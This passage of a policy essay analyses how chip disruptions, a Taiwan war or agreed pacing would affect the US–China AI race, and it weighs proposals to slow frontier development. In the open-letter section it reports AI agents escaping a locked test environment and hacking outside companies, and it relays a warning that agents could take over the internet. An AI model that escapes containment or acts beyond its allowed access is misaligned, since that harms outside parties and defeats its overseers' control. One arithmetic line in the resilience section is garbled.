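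Suppose American labs lead by six months, which is within the range of three to eight estimated earlier, and a disruption costs them d months. If Chinese labs lose a share s of that time too, the American lead becomes:

6 − (1 − s) × d

| American delay | Share passed on to China | Who leads afterwards | When the first developer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | None | China, by 1 month | 6 months later than planned |
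| 7 months | Half | United States, by 2.5 months | 7 months later |
| 24 months | None | China, by 18 months | 6 months later |
| 24 months | Half | China, by 6 months | 18 months later |
| 24 months | All | United States, by 6 months | 24 months later |

People who fear Chinese dominance care most about who leads, while those who fear losing control of AI care more about the last column, since an uncontrollable system would be dangerous whoever built it. If Chinese labs lost no time, a two-year American setback would give the world only six extra months.

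Nobody has measured how much of an American slowdown would pass on to Chinese labs. The share is probably well above zero, because Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier with far less compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of smuggling chips and stealing American advances to hold the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. A country following this strategy would slow down when the country it copied did. But if Chinese labs overtook American ones, they would have little left to copy and would have to make further advances themselves.

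### What losing the lead could mean

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but first sets out the best case for it. The argument is that AGI is feasible soon, and whoever alone controls it could dominate everyone else. A country's security therefore depends on who builds it first, and its rivals are racing or soon will be. If all of that is true, a setback of a few months at the wrong moment could leave a country permanently behind.

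Many powerful Americans worry that a rival state will overtake the United States in AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

The weakest premise is that a small lead brings domination. RAND's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* suggests that being first may not be decisive as frontier models become easier to get. Chinese labs have trailed for years without American AI dominating China, so American labs could presumably survive a few months in second place. This argument would fail if AI took over AI research and a lead of months suddenly became enormous.

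Bessent also treated China's choice as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but that a country can influence whether its opponent does.

A shrinking lead could also make AI less safe. An American developer eight months ahead of its Chinese rivals can spend two months testing a model and still be six months ahead. If an embargo delayed it by five months but did not slow its rivals, the same tests would use up two of the remaining three months, and managers might skip them.

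This argument works better for a government than for a single company. A lab's nearest rivals are usually American, so if it slowed down alone, they would overtake it long before a Chinese lab did. An embargo would slow all the American labs and might hardly change the gaps between them. Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run shows that a lab can sometimes be cautious even with rivals that close. But the national lead allows much more caution only if the American labs slow down together.

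### The compute balance after a Taiwan war

A war that closed Taiwan's factories would leave both the United States and China short of chips. The balance afterwards would depend on the chips each side had already installed, what its own factories could make, and which models it could steal.

The United States would start far ahead of China, with about seven times as much of the AI compute added since 2022. In the cut-off example above, American labs begin with 100 units of compute and lose 90% of their new supply, which leaves them with 115 units after one year and 153 after two. Suppose Chinese labs begin with 14 units and had also planned to grow their compute 2.5-fold a year.

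| What happens to China's compute | American advantage after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| China loses 90% of its new supply too | 7.1 times | 7.1 times |
| China loses two thirds of it | 5.5 times | 4.0 times |
| China loses none of it | 3.3 times | 1.7 times |
| China's stock grows fivefold a year | 1.6 times | 0.4 times |

In AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the chip sales Trump approved would triple the computing power China adds in a year. If China came to rely on those sales and a war stopped them, it would lose two thirds of its new supply. The loss could be smaller, because Beijing held companies back from completing the purchases, or larger, because Chinese factories have relied on South Korean memory and foreign technicians.

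If the American advantage fell from seven times to four, Chinese labs would gain about four or five months, according to the long-run rule of Whitfill and colleagues. That could erase the American lead but would not give China a long one.

A toy simulation posted online in 2025 had a more pessimistic result because its author chose more pessimistic assumptions. The leading American lab's supply of new compute fell to an eighteenth, while the Chinese lab's compute kept growing fivefold a year, unaffected by the war. China also stole the best American model, which closed the gap at once. In one version, the American lead then shrank to three or eight months, depending on the date of the invasion, but without the theft the American lab kept its lead. The simulation helps identify two things worth knowing: how many chips China could make during a war, and how well the American labs guard their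 models. Because its results depend on the assumptions chosen, it is not evidence about who would win.

A country that steals American AI technology also needs chips to use it. If AI agents are doing the research, a country with a quarter of the United States' compute can run only about a quarter as many copies of the same model.

### The case for buying time

In July 2026, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because society might need "the option to buy time", but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They added that each company and country is under intense pressure not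 to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the whole internet. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

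Safety researchers also need advanced models, so slower AI development might slow progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons: results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and strong models could do some of the alignment research themselves.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have plenty to work on. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

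In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI consider human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI worldwide, and eventually to use that switch. The halt would last until researchers could justify confidence in resuming, which might take decades.

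These estimates matter for judging how much an accidental delay would help. The 12-to-18-month delay from a two-year embargo could provide much of the time still needed for alignment if that is only another year or two, but would provide less than a tenth of it if alignment needs 20 years.

### Slowing by agreement and slowing by force

Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures by how much of each major risk they carry. "Lock-in" means that a harmful regime becomes permanent.

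| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an off switch and agree to halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| Threats of sabotage keep AI slow | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| The US government races for control | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies carry on with light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |

The ratings are the judgement of two people who favour a halt, but they rate threats of sabotage, the idea behind MAIM, as no worse than an American race on any of the four risks. Slower AI still has some benefit when fear causes the slowdown. But that row describes a world where threats might be enough. In a war over Taiwan, the danger they rate high would already have happened, and a few more months for alignment research would do little to make up for it.

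An agreement would also leave researchers better placed to use the time. Lifland and colleagues suggest four ways for the US government to slow its own labs:

- The government could order a temporary pause in improving frontier models, for instance by making labs use all their compute to serve customers.
- It could require labs to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results from that research.
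- It could let labs use a model for AI research only if the model finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- It could cap the risk a company may run, as measured by independent assessors.

Under the second option, a lab could use at most 5% of its compute for private work on making models more capable, and a quarter would be reserved for safety research. An embargo would not reserve any compute for safety research. The labs would keep their existing chips and could go on studying existing models, but their managers would be under pressure to use every spare chip to catch up.

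Lifland and colleagues consider the fourth option ideal, though they warn that risk assessment is subjective and easy for a bad government to abuse. Their example of a limit, 1% existential risk a month, also looks high, because a company that ran at the limit for a year would impose a risk of 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%.

Amodei's November proposal is milder. He wants American law to require risk assessments, testing, audits, and independent evaluators who work inside the labs, as some bank supervisors work inside banks. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that builds its successors and pace frontier development more generally. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version of the speed limit, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer period of nine months.

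In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the call for legislation but thinks that Anthropic, by racing, encourages other labs to race. Both criticisms are fair, but they support public rules and outside inspectors more than they support rejecting pacing.

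China is a harder problem. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, coordination among democracies is not enough. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle China's AI progress unless it agrees to a deal in which both countries slow down. Amodei would keep the export controls and also negotiate. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it might also cause the disruption that the deal was meant to avoid, because China has answered several American restrictions by restricting mineral exports.

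Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The think tank IFP recommends that the two countries use their talks to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. A war over Taiwan would probably end such talks and the best chance of a slowdown that both countries could verify.

### A rebound when the chips return

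A slowdown might also be followed by a burst of faster progress. Researchers would keep improving their methods while chips were scarce, and when supply returned they could apply all the improvements at once, on far more hardware.

In the cut-off example, if full deliveries resumed after a year, the labs would fit roughly 14 months of normal progress into the next 12. The example assumes that algorithms normally become six times as efficient each year and planned compute grows 2.5-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. In the embargo year, compute grows by only 15% and algorithms improve at about 80% of their usual pace, so effective compute grows 4.8-fold. In the second year, with full deliveries, compute grows 4.3-fold and effective compute about 26-fold.

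A short blockade could cause a sharper jump. If Taiwan's factories kept working and finished chips piled up on the island, the labs might receive the missing 135 units at once after it ended, and more than double their compute as fast as they could install them. Safety testers would then have less time between models.

In both cases the labs would be catching up to where they would have been without the delay. To get further than that, they would need to find methods they would have missed with plentiful chips. There is some precedent for this, since Brookings reports that Chinese companies turned to algorithmic and engineering solutions because they lacked compute. But a lab with fewer chips runs fewer experiments. A rebound would therefore undo some of the benefit of a delay but would not make the delay harmful overall.

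A planned slowdown could also end in a sudden jump in the compute used for training. If a rule reserved 70% of compute for customers, labs could keep buying chips and switch them to training on the day the rule ended. Regulators could limit the jump by relaxing the rule in stages, which nobody could arrange after a blockade.

### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. This strategy, which they call "AGI Rideout", does not depend on winning the AI race or slowing it. They draw on the Cold War, when similar measures helped stabilise the nuclear rivalry. Rivals would have less reason to attack American AI if an attack would achieve little, and Washington would have less reason to panic about a rival's breakthrough that it could withstand.

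Their RAND colleague Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic argument for resilience. He expects accidents with AI to become a normal part of life, so what counts is the benefit that remains after paying for them. Suppose one country gets advanced AI now, gains 100 units a year and loses 60 to accidents. Another gets it two years later, gains the same 100 and loses only 20. The second country draws level after four years:

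40 × 4 = 80 × (4 − 2) = 160

If Jackson is right, a two-year American setback need not be a lasting defeat. But his argument covers damaging accidents short of a national catastrophe, and it assumes that the country in front does not use its lead to stop the other from catching up.

People who believe in a decisive first-mover advantage can make the same objection to Rideout, since no amount of spare capacity would help a country that its rival could disarm. Barnett and Scher's argument also applies to Rideout, though they wrote a year before the Rideout paper appeared. They think any strategy that lets frontier AI development continue without the means to halt it carries an unacceptable risk, and stronger data centres would not control a superintelligence inside them.

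Resilience could provoke a rival. If mild sabotage no longer worked, a government determined to stop an American project might turn to missiles. New defences against AI-enabled weapons might also look like preparations for an attack.

These objections are serious if superintelligence is near. They are weaker against practical measures such as packaging chips in Arizona, which would make a blockade of Taiwan less damaging and therefore a little less tempting. Such measures are also compatible with an agreed slowdown. Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint, and a government that felt less exposed to a sudden cut-off could more easily slow its own labs.
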